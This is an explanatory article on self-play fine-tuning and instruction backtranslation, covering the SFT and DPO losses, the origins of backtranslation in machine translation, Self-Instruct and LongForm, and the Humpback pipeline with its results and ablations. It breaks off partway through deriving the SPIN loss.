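# Self-play fine-tuning and instruction backtranslation: how language models generate their own training signal

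## Background: demonstrations, preference labels and self-generated training data

Self-play fine-tuning and instruction backtranslation are two methods for teaching a language model to answer requests without paying people to compare its answers. Pre-training on a very large body of text teaches a language model to continue a passage, but not to answer questions reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large pre-trained model that was given a sentence to complete about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush and then continued with fragments of web pages. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, and it has traditionally needed people both to write good answers and to compare the model's answers.

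Both methods have the model do part of this work. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), in which a model learns to prefer existing good answers over answers sampled from its own previous version. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed instruction backtranslation, in which a model writes instructions for existing human text and trains on the pairs that it rates highly. Why either method should work is not obvious, since a model's own output contains only what the model could already produce. The standard training losses let us state this difficulty precisely.

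### Learning from demonstrations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $m$ tokens is the product of the steps:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Long answers have very small probabilities, so training uses logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum.

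A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that the model should imitate, written by a person or by a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give such answers high probability, by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution from which the demonstrations come. Only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss, so the model does not learn to write users' questions.

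Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and 80% of the demonstrations give A. A model that assigns 0.5 to each answer has a loss of 0.693 (with natural logarithms). Moving to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the loss to 0.500. Going further, to 0.95 and 0.05, raises it to 0.640, because the demonstrations that give B now add a large loss. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the data.

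The 0.500 that remains is the entropy of the demonstrations, the part of the loss that comes from their own variety and that no model can remove. Whatever lies above it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

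It comes to 0.193 for the evenly split model, 0.140 for the overconfident one and zero for the one that matches the data.

If the evenly split model generates its own training answers, it produces A half the time, and the loss on those samples is lowest at the probabilities the model already has, 0.5 and 0.5. Averaged over many samples, the update is zero. But a small batch can introduce random error. If seven of ten samples happen to be A, training moves the model towards 0.7, the next batch comes from the shifted model, and nothing corrects the error. The long-run result is called model collapse, in which rare facts and styles disappear and small mistakes grow from round to round. Lambert adds that collapse mostly occurs with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and that mixing in human data and filtering strongly for quality largely prevent it. Self-generated answers can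 therefore be useful, but training needs another signal to separate the good ones from the bad.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

The usual source of that signal is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. To learn from such labels one needs a model of how they arise, and the common choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

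$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the labels and then train the language model to write answers that score well under it. The objective has two parts:

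$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The second part, KL regularisation, is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT checkpoint (the model saved after SFT). The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and discourages a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model in the two-answer example gives both answers equal probability and the reward is one unit higher for A, the best model under this objective gives A a probability of 0.73 when $\beta$ is 1, 0.88 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and more than 0.9999 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

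Those figures come from an exact solution. The model that maximises the objective is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this equation around. Solved for the reward, it reads $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a loss on the language model itself, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. This is direct preference optimization (DPO):

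$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The first fraction divides the probability of $y_w$ under the new model by its probability under the reference, and the second does the same for $y_l$. Each log-ratio times $\beta$ acts as an implicit reward. The sigmoid converts the gap between the two rewards into the probability that the model orders the pair correctly, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a larger weight when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. At the start, the model equals the reference, so both ratios are one and the loss is 0.693.

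SPIN reuses this expression, but $y_w$ is a demonstration, $y_l$ is an answer generated by the previous checkpoint, and that checkpoint is also the reference model.

A weakness of the expression is that it depends only on the gap between its two terms. If the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.2 each and $\beta$ is 0.1, a model that moves them to 0.4 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.626. A model that moves them to 0.1 and 0.01 has a lower loss, 0.585, even though it has halved the probability of the preferred answer and raised the total probability of answers outside the pair from 0.6 to 0.89. Lambert calls this preference displacement. How much it matters in practice is not well understood.

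### What labels cost, and what judges get wrong

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Human data also takes time to collect. A data vendor may deliver a smaller contract, worth about half a million dollars, over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good share of the early batches. Buyers need to book work in high-demand subjects, such as mathematics, weeks ahead. Preference labels also become less useful as training changes the model whose answers they compare. Demonstrations stay useful for longer because they record a good answer to a prompt, regardless of what the current model would write.

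A cheaper alternative to human preference labels is a model-as-judge, a language model used to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) took the probabilities that such a judge assigned to the tokens "1" and "2", averaged them over both orders of the answers to cancel position bias, and used the results in place of human labels. On a summarisation task, human evaluators preferred the resulting model to its SFT baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for a model trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, on helpful dialogue, the judge scored answers directly during training and was the same checkpoint that the trained model started from. Evaluators still preferred the trained model 66% of the time, so a model can evidently recognise better answers than it usually writes. The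 judge's weights stayed fixed in that experiment, whereas in a self-judged loop, where one model both writes the answers and decides which are better, the judge usually changes with every round.

These percentages are win rates, the share of test prompts on which a judge, human or machine, prefers one model's answer to a reference model's. At 50%, the judge prefers each model equally often. Li and colleagues report win rates from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model.

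Machine judges have biases that affect both the labels and the win rates. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The models favoured markdown formatting by 0.10 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means always, but they differed on length, ranging from 0.44 in favour of longer answers to 0.12 in favour of shorter ones. Some judges also overrate their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet even after controlling for length, but not in Llama 3 8B. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that naive comparisons can mix such bias with real differences in quality.

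Win rates also become outdated quickly. Most experiments on SPIN, instruction backtranslation and their successors used models from 2023 to 2025 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model, and Li and colleagues tested instruction backtranslation on models with 7 to 70 billion. The scores are useful for seeing how a method behaves and which of its parts produce the improvement, but they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

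### Anchors, and three questions

A stronger model can supply answers as well as labels. Training on its outputs is called distillation. Distilled answers can serve the same purpose in training as human ones, but they can make a method look more self-sufficient than it is. Chen and colleagues describe their demonstrations as human data, but the prompts and answers in their main experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models. Distillation is now common practice. Lambert judges that, except on the hardest reasoning problems, distilled answers are now better than those most human writers can provide at scale.

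What a demonstration offers, whoever wrote it, is that it does not move. An anchor is the part of the training signal that stays fixed while the model changes, such as a set of demonstrations or a body of web text. A frozen judge is an anchor too, if a less transparent one. To find the anchor in a training scheme, and to see how much it constrains, one can ask:

1. Who wrote the answers?
2. Who ranks or selects them?
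3. At what model does training stop?

The last question is about the fixed point, a model that a further round of training would leave unchanged.

| Scheme | Who wrote the answers | Who ranks or selects them | Where training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or a stronger model | No one; every demonstration counts as good | At the distribution of the demonstrations |
| DPO | Usually the SFT checkpoint or other models | People or a judge model | At the reference model, reweighted by the reward that the labels imply |
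| SPIN | Demonstrations on one side, the previous checkpoint on the other | A fixed rule: the demonstration always wins | At the distribution of the demonstrations |
| Instruction backtranslation | People, in web text and a small set of seed examples; the model writes the web text's instructions | The model, by rating each new pair | When a new round of ratings would keep the same pairs |
| Self-judged loop | The model | The model | At no point that outside data determines |

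The entries describe idealised versions of the methods, with enough data and perfect optimisation. For SPIN, Chen and colleagues prove where training stops under such assumptions, and acknowledge that the fixed target also limits how good the model can become. The model has more influence in instruction backtranslation, because it trains on answers selected using its own ratings, but people wrote all the answers it can choose from. In a pure self-judged loop, the same model writes the answers and judges them. If it overrates long answers, it will learn to write them, and the next round's judge will be derived from that model.

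## 2015 to 2023: from machine translation to instruction backtranslation

Instruction backtranslation takes its name and central idea from machine translation. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, wanted to train translation systems on text that existed in only one language. For English-to-German translation, they had 4.2 million sentence pairs and 160 million German sentences with no English counterpart. They first trained a German-to-English system and used it to translate 3.6 million of the unpaired German sentences. Each machine-made English sentence became an input, and the human-written German sentence it came from became the target output. They then trained the English-to-German system on a mixture of these synthetic pairs and the real ones.

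On news articles from 2015, this raised the system's score from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference. To check whether the system had simply benefited from seeing more German, Sennrich and colleagues paired extra German sentences with a one-word dummy input. The score rose only to 23.2, which suggests that English sentences helped much more than dummy inputs, even when the English was flawed. They also found that too large a share of dummy inputs taught the system to ignore its input.

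The machine-translated English could also be quite badly flawed without doing much harm. Sennrich and colleagues translated the same German text with three German-to-English systems, and the best scored 6 BLEU higher than the worst. The English-to-German systems trained on the results differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 BLEU. Sennrich and colleagues expected backtranslation to tolerate errors better than self-training, in which a model learns from outputs it produced itself, because people had written the outputs used in backtranslation.

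### Why errors in the input cost less

The training loss supports that expectation. Let $p_{\text{human}}(y)$ be the distribution of human sentences in the target language and $q(x \mid y)$ the reverse model. Training on synthetic pairs minimises

$$L_{\text{BT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{human}},\; \hat{x} \sim q(x \mid y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x})$$

With enough data and a perfect fit, the model that minimises this loss is

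$$p^*(y \mid \hat{x}) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)\, q(\hat{x} \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{human}}(y')\, q(\hat{x} \mid y')}$$

By Bayes' rule, an accurate reverse model leads to an accurate forward model. Errors in the reverse model make the forward model worse, but the forward model still gives probability only to sentences that people wrote.

Suppose two German sentences, A and B, are equally common and have the English translations *a* and *b*. If the reverse model translates each correctly 90% of the time and confuses them otherwise, the forward model will translate *a* as A 90% of the time and as B 10% of the time. If the reverse model is right only half the time, the forward model will pick A or B at random regardless of the English input, so its output will be good German but useless as a translation.

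Suppose a forward model translates *a* correctly 90% of the time and otherwise writes a garbled German sentence. If it trains on its own translations, it also learns to write the garbled sentence. In backtranslation, a garbled sentence can appear only as an input, and few users will ever type it.

### Noise and tags

Adding some noise to the synthetic input can even improve the translation model. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) compared several ways of producing the synthetic English sentences. The usual method, beam search, looks for the most probable translation. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. A third method takes the beam search output, deletes a tenth of the words, blanks out another tenth and shuffles the rest by up to three positions. Across five test sets, training on real pairs alone gave an average of 31.0 BLEU. Adding beam search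 translations raised this to 31.8, sampled ones to 33.5 and noised ones to 33.4. The paper attributed the gains to more varied inputs, which are harder to fit and so carry more information.

Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, offered the simpler explanation that noise helps the model recognize which inputs are synthetic. They left the machine-made sentences clean and put a reserved token, or tag, in front of each. On English to German, tagging averaged 34.8 BLEU, compared with 34.7 with noise and 33.1 with neither. When they added noise to both the real and the synthetic sentences, so that it no longer distinguished them, tagging the synthetic ones raised the score from 32.1 to 33.5. If noise helped mainly by adding variety, the tag should have made little difference.

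The tag mattered most where real data was plentiful. On English to French, with 41 million real pairs, untagged synthetic data lowered the average score from 32.8 to 29.2, while tagged data raised it to 34.1. Caswell and colleagues ran each set-up only once. They proposed that synthetic pairs combine helpful human output with harmful patterns typical of machine translation, and that the tag lets the model separate the two. When they had a trained model translate real sentences with the tag attached, quality fell by 2.9 BLEU and the model copied more words from the input, a pattern also found in the synthetic data.

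Tags do not always help. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) tested two language pairs with little real data and found that tagging beat plain backtranslation by 1.89 BLEU for English and German but trailed it by 0.23 for English and Vietnamese. Papers also differ on what the tag marks. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which covers a translation system for about 200 languages, describes tagging as a way to help a model distinguish noisy data and avoid overfitting to it. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) instead treats the tag as a rough label for the style of the output, which is often a human translation in ordinary sentence pairs but was originally written in the target language in backtranslated pairs.

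Two limits of backtranslation also apply to instructions. First, the reverse model needs a minimum amount of real data. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* found that sampling became worse than beam search with only 80,000 real pairs, because the translations were already poor and sampling added more noise. Second, synthetic inputs differ from the ones a system will receive in use. *The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) cites findings that backtranslation mainly improves scores on test sentences first written in the target language, whose inputs are themselves translations. A model trained on machine-written instructions might likewise handle tidy, machine-like requests better than the ones people actually type.

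### Who should write the answer?

Instruction data has the same two sides, and in *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a model write both. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. To get new instructions, they prompted GPT-3 with eight existing ones at a time, six written by people and two by the model. GPT-3 then wrote any input the task needed and an answer. Simple rules removed bad results, such as instructions worded too much like an existing one. They fine-tuned GPT-3 itself on the resulting 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

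On a benchmark of 119 unseen language tasks, the model's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human data, scored 40.8. But the original GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and had failed to stop at the right point, so learning the format alone could have raised its score a lot.

One of the researchers checked 200 examples by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the answer was correct and acceptable in only 58%. Every part of the example was valid in 54%. GPT-3 was evidently much better at inventing tasks than at doing them. Wang and colleagues argued that most of the faulty examples were still partly correct or in the right format, which can be enough for a model that hasn't learned the format. Such examples are less helpful for a model that already has, because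 training on them also teaches it to copy the mistakes.

For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues had already had GPT-3 choose a label first and then write an input to match, which is backtranslation on a very small scale. When GPT-3 wrote the input first, it tended to favour one label. For instance, when asked for examples of grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.

There were two ways to improve the answers. One was distillation from a stronger model. Alpaca, an early fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, did this by pairing queries generated in the style of Self-Instruct with answers from text-davinci-003, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). The other was to use answers that people had already written.

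In *LongForm*, Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) started with human-written text, taking 10,000 documents from C4, a large web corpus, and the opening paragraphs of 5,000 Wikipedia articles. For C4, they kept only pages whose links had received at least three upvotes on Reddit, grouped them by topic and took one from each group. They then asked text-davinci-003 what instruction each text could be answering. This produced 15,000 pairs, and they added 12,739 more from sources such as question-and-answer sites and existing language datasets.

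A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on this data had a METEOR score of 19.7 on recipes, long answers and short stories, against 14.6 for the same model trained on Alpaca's data. METEOR measures overlap with human reference texts, so it favours a model that has learned to write like the web. Comparing parts of the dataset is more informative. Training on the existing language datasets alone gave a score of 13.6, and adding the reverse-instruction pairs raised it to 19.9.

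Crowd workers judged 97 of 100 generated instructions relevant to their texts. Köksal and colleagues compare this with Self-Instruct's 54%, but that figure also required a correct answer, while the crowd workers checked only whether the instruction suited the text. A closer comparison is with the 92% of Self-Instruct's instructions that described a valid task, which leaves a much smaller gap. The main advantage of *LongForm* is that a person wrote the text paired with each instruction. Those texts also cause its main weakness, because news articles and similar texts run long, and the trained models sometimes gave long responses to simple questions. *LongForm* also still depended on a stronger model to write the instructions.

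### Instruction backtranslation, step by step

In August 2023, Li and colleagues removed that dependence. They had the model under training write the instructions, and added a step in which it rated the resulting pairs. Their method assumes that some part of the web would make a good answer to some user's request, and that a model can work out what the request would be. It has five steps:

1. **Choose the seed data.** Li and colleagues took 3,200 pairs from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They used only English answers to a first question, and only those that annotators had ranked best.
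2. **Collect web text.** They cut pages from the ClueWeb corpus into sections, each consisting of a header and the text under it. They kept sections of 600 to 3,000 characters and removed repetitive ones and those with empty or navigational headers. This left 502,133 candidate answers.
3. **Write the instructions (self-augmentation).** They fine-tuned LLaMA on the seed pairs in reverse, so that it learned $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of an instruction given its answer. This backward model then wrote one instruction for each web section.
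4. **Rate the pairs (self-curation).** They fine-tuned a second copy of LLaMA on the seed pairs in the normal direction. This model, $M_0$, gave a short reason and a score from 1 to 5 for each new pair. Pairs that scored highly enough joined the seed data.
5. **Repeat the rating.** They fine-tuned LLaMA on the seed data and the selected pairs to produce $M_1$, which rated the candidates again. The new selection, together with the seed data, trained the final model, $M_2$. Li and colleagues called the resulting models Humpback.

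The method needs no new preference labels, but human preferences affected the seed data because Li and colleagues used Open Assistant's rankings to choose it. The second round reuses the same web text and machine-written instructions and changes only which examples are selected.

Li and colleagues also borrowed the tag from machine translation. During training, they added the sentence "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" to every seed example and "Answer with knowledge from web search" to every web example. These system prompts, or standing instructions, let the model learn from web pages without always writing in their style. In effect, they mark a difference in the style of the output, as the tag does in the *Translationese* reading.

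### One web page through the pipeline

One of the web sections that Li and colleagues print states that diamond engagement rings became more popular in the Art Deco era, with the round old European cut as the favourite. It then briefly describes the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, with a date or an inventor for each. The backward model produced this instruction from the text: "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era."

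The match is good but inexact. The passage on the baguette cut says that it became fashionable in the period, but the passage on the emerald cut says only that jewellers standardised it in the 1940s, after Art Deco had passed. Nobody wrote the page to answer this question, and the backward model generated the request that the page comes closest to answering.

$M_0$ then receives the instruction, the page and a description of each score. A score of 1 is for answers that are incomplete, off-topic or promotional, or that read like a forum post. A 2 is for text that covers most of the request without answering it directly. A 3 means the answer is helpful and complete but reads like a blog or web page. A 4 is for an answer that reads as though an AI assistant wrote it, and a 5 is for a perfect answer that shows expert knowledge. The diamond page has no advertising or personal stories, but it looks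 like an excerpt from a jeweller's website. A careful rater could defend a 3 or a 4.

Moving from 3 to 4 depends largely on style. The description does not require fact-checking, and $M_0$ has no source to check facts against. If the page passes, it becomes the answer in a training example, with the instruction and the web-search prompt as the input. If it fails, it is left out for that round.

Another printed example shows why selection is necessary. The text is a brochure in which a company called Inclusive Sports Coaching describes its own programmes. The backward model invented a user who owns this company and wants to know what to include in materials for parents. The instruction is fluent and plausible, but the brochure doesn't answer it, because it gives no advice about what to include. The brochure is also promotional, so a model that followed the description would give it a 1. A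 backward model can write a plausible request for almost any text, so a plausible request is weak evidence that the text is a good answer.

### Results and ablations

In the second round, 41,821 pairs, or 8% of the candidates, met the strictest threshold, a score of at least 4.5. A threshold of 4 kept 195,043 pairs. Selection shortened the instructions much more than the answers. At the strictest threshold, the average instruction fell from 352 characters to 115, while the average answer fell from 1,722 to 1,663. Answers in the seed data averaged 1,072 characters.

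The AlpacaEval win rates below are from 2023. LIMA and Guanaco are LLaMA models that other groups fine-tuned on human-written data. Guanaco's data came from Open Assistant, as did Humpback's seed data.

| Model | Size | Human-annotated examples | All examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 65B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62.70% |
| Guanaco | 65B | 9,000 | 9,000 | 71.80% |
| Humpback | 65B | 3,200 | 45,000 | 83.71% |
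| Humpback (LLaMA 2) | 70B | 3,200 | 45,000 | 87.94% |
| LLaMA 2 Chat | 70B | 1.4 million | 5.7 million | 92.66% |

Humpback beat every LLaMA model in its size class that used no distillation, except Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat, which had over 400 times as many human annotations. Distillation was still more effective at the same size. Vicuna, trained on 140,000 examples from OpenAI's models, scored 88.99% with 33 billion parameters, while Humpback scored 79.84%. Human raters roughly agreed with GPT-4. Part of Humpback's advantage may come from longer answers, since it learned from answers about 55% longer than those in its seed data and some judges favour length.

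The ablations, in which Li and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, explain more than the leaderboard does. They ran the main ones on the 7-billion-parameter model:

- **Web pairs without selection.** These brought no improvement at any dataset size. In some runs, more data made the model worse.
- **Selected web pairs without seed data.** The model improved as the dataset grew, but did no better than a model trained on seed data alone.
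- **Selected web pairs and seed data together.** This gave large gains over either source alone, and they continued up to the largest dataset tested, about 40,000 pairs.

The result without selection seems to contradict *LongForm*, where unrated pairs helped a great deal, but several differences could explain this. Köksal and colleagues had a stronger model write the instructions, and they used Reddit votes to filter the pages, which is a form of human selection. They also measured overlap with human text, whereas Li and colleagues asked a judge which answer was better. The ablation shows that a filter is needed when a weak model writes instructions for ordinary web text, but not that every dataset with generated instructions needs one.

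Li and colleagues also measured how quickly a model improved as each dataset grew, by fitting the curve $w = \alpha \log N + C$, where $w$ is the win rate and $N$ the number of examples. The slope $\alpha$ was 6.95 for Humpback's data, 4.43 for Open Assistant and 1.99 for Alpaca. Doubling Humpback's data therefore raised the win rate by about 1.6 times as many percentage points as doubling Open Assistant's. This counted against a popular view at the time, that a few thousand excellent examples are enough to turn a model into an assistant.

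The evidence for the system prompts is weaker. A model trained and tested without them had a win rate of 60.0%. When they were used in training, the rate was 62.7% if the test prompt included the assistant sentence or neither sentence, and 66.5% if it included both. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the smaller gain could easily be chance and even the larger one is uncertain. It is surprising that using both sentences worked best, because no training example had included both. Adding the synthetic-data tag at test time had lowered quality in translation, but the equivalent sentence may have helped here because the web data's answers were worth imitating, apart from their style.

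On tests of knowledge, the fine-tuning seems mostly to have made existing knowledge easier to use. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 54.8% and Humpback scored 59.0% when given only the question. But the original model reached 63.4% when it saw five solved examples first. Humpback did worse than the original model on some other tests. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 82.2% and the Humpback version scored 74.5%.

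### How well did the model choose?

One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 20% of them, about 50, to be good. Li and colleagues then compared three selectors on these pairs. Precision is the share of selected pairs that are good, and recall is the share of good pairs that the selector finds. $M_0$ had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.09, $M_1$ had 0.52 and 0.44, and GPT-4 had 0.88 and 0.92. In approximate counts, this means:

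| Selector | Pairs kept | Good pairs kept | Bad pairs kept | Good pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ | 10 | 4 or 5 | 6 | 45 or 46 |
| $M_1$ | 42 | 22 | 20 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 46 | 6 | 4 |

$M_0$ improves the dataset even though it is a poor selector by ordinary standards, because a selector only has to accept good pairs at a higher rate than bad ones. It keeps 9% of the good pairs and about 3% of the bad ones, which raises the share of good pairs from 20% to 44%.

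Low recall does little harm when the pool is large. If 20% of the 502,133 candidates were good, a selector that found only 9% of those roughly 100,000 pairs would still collect about 9,000, almost three times the size of the seed set. Discarding so many good pairs would be hard to accept if human annotators had written them, but unused web text costs almost nothing.

These rates cannot carry over exactly to the full pool, because $M_1$ kept 17% of the hand-labelled pairs but the second round kept only 8% of all candidates. If the precision of 0.52 did hold, the expert would have rejected about 20,000 of the 41,821 pairs in the final dataset. The model still improved. Some of those pairs were probably only slightly worse than the ones the expert approved, since a text that passes for an assistant's answer has at least some of the right features. The seed data also continued to provide examples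 of the right style.

Li and colleagues use the comparison to argue that repeating the process works because better models select better data. The counts support a narrower claim. $M_0$ kept only about ten pairs, too few to tell whether its precision differed from that of $M_1$, but the number of good pairs found clearly rose, from 4 or 5 to 22. $M_1$ gave high scores more often and was at least as accurate when it did.

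The effect on training is harder to see. For each selector, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 of the selected pairs. The win rates were 35.7% for $M_0$, 37.7% for $M_1$ and 41.0% for GPT-4, with standard errors of about 3 points. This is the expected order, but $M_1$ leads $M_0$ by only 2 points, and even the 5.3-point difference between $M_0$ and GPT-4 could be due to chance. Because every dataset had 100 pairs, the test also doesn't measure the main advantage of $M_1$, which is that it finds more pairs.

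### Better answers that are still wrong

Li and colleagues compared Humpback with its seed model on 251 test prompts and found 41 on which Humpback beat text-davinci-003 and the seed model did not. Fifteen of these asked for information, fifteen for advice, six for a piece of writing and two for a recipe, while only three needed reasoning. The count leaves out prompts on which the web data made the answer worse, so it shows where the gains were but not the size of the net gain.

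The paper's example of better mathematical reasoning is a problem about finding the average speed of a runner who completes a 3-mile course twice, in 20 minutes and then in 25. The seed model counts only one lap and answers 4 miles per hour. Humpback correctly calculates that the runner covered 6 miles in 45 minutes, but gives his speed as 13.33 miles per hour. The right answer is 8, since 45 minutes is 0.75 hours. Dividing 6 by 0.45, as though 45 minutes were 0.45 hours, produces Humpback's figure.

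Humpback's working is clearer and more of it is correct, but its final answer is further from the truth than the seed model's. An evaluator who looks at the layout and the first two steps could easily prefer Humpback's answer. Another of the paper's examples, instructions for making a steam engine from a beer can, has a similar problem. The seed model describes a toy that the user blows into through a straw. Humpback's version uses steam and has more parts and more explanation, but it tells the reader to drill four holes in the bottom of the can, plug two of them, and fill the can with water, which would leak out through the other two.

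Other examples show a real improvement. When a user asks for science fiction books to buy as a gift, the seed model lists ten titles, while Humpback adds a sentence about each. One would expect this kind of change from training on informative web pages, and it is consistent with the large share of advice and information prompts among the 41.

Li and colleagues themselves report that Humpback also failed at requests for a fixed format, such as ASCII art of a cat, a sentence in which every word begins with Y, or a pattern for a Braille printer. Sections of running text under a web header contain few answers of this kind, and rating can't add answers that are missing from the pool. They propose a larger pool, or one with more of the rare formats.

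"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" also warns that web text could strengthen social biases. On a test of recognising biased statements, Humpback's average accuracy was 60.3%, against 50.0% for the original LLaMA. On statements about gender, however, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.4%. The paper notes that being better at recognising biased statements doesn't make a model less likely to write them. On 30 sensitive prompts, Humpback mostly answered cautiously or refused, and did so more often with the assistant sentence as its system prompt. This caution probably came from the seed data, since web pages seldom refuse a request.

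### What human text guarantees

In the Bayes' rule example, a bad reverse model produced good German that didn't match the English. Instruction backtranslation has the same strength and weakness. If the backward model writes the wrong instruction for a page, the result is a well-written answer that doesn't match it, but the model never learns to imitate its own phrasing. A bias in the ratings also has limited room to grow. If $M_0$ overrates long lists, it can select the longest lists on the web, but it cannot write longer ones for $M_1$ to rate. The self-rewarding models that followed in January 2024 lack that limit because they rate their own answers.

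A page written by a person can still be false, incomplete or unsuitable as an assistant's reply. People write advertisements and repeat mistakes, and the rating step mainly checks whether a text sounds right. Later methods have a model rewrite the page into a better reply, but the model then writes part of the answer. With each new crawl of the web, it also becomes less certain that a person wrote the original page.

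Good training text does not ensure that the model will write equally good text. Humpback produced the figure of 13.33 itself, after training on tens of thousands of human answers. Supervised fine-tuning on instruction-answer pairs shows a model what to write but never shows it its own wrong answers.

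## January 2024: self-play fine-tuning against earlier checkpoints

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) released self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) on 2 January. The method uses the model's own answers in the training loss as examples to avoid.

Chen and colleagues began with a model that had gone through SFT. Its answers were still worse than the demonstrations it had trained on, and more SFT on the same data did not close the gap. One prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration begins with a disclaimer about having no access to current data, then names buses as historically the most popular choice. The model answered that 55% of commuters drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. It probably made up these figures, which look like survey results.

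SFT deals with such a mistake only indirectly. It raises the probability of the demonstration, and other answers become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one. The SFT loss doesn't single out the invented percentages, whereas the SPIN loss includes them in the answer to make less likely.

### Deriving the loss

Chen and colleagues describe each round as a game between two players. The opponent is the previous checkpoint, $p_{\theta_t}$, which writes an answer $y'$ to every prompt in the dataset. The main player is a scoring function $f(x,y)$ that should give demonstrations higher scores than the opponent's answers. In its simplest form, the main player maximises the average gap:

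$$f_{t+1} = \arg\max_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big], \qquad y \sim p_{\text{data}}, \;\; y' \sim p_{\theta_t}$$

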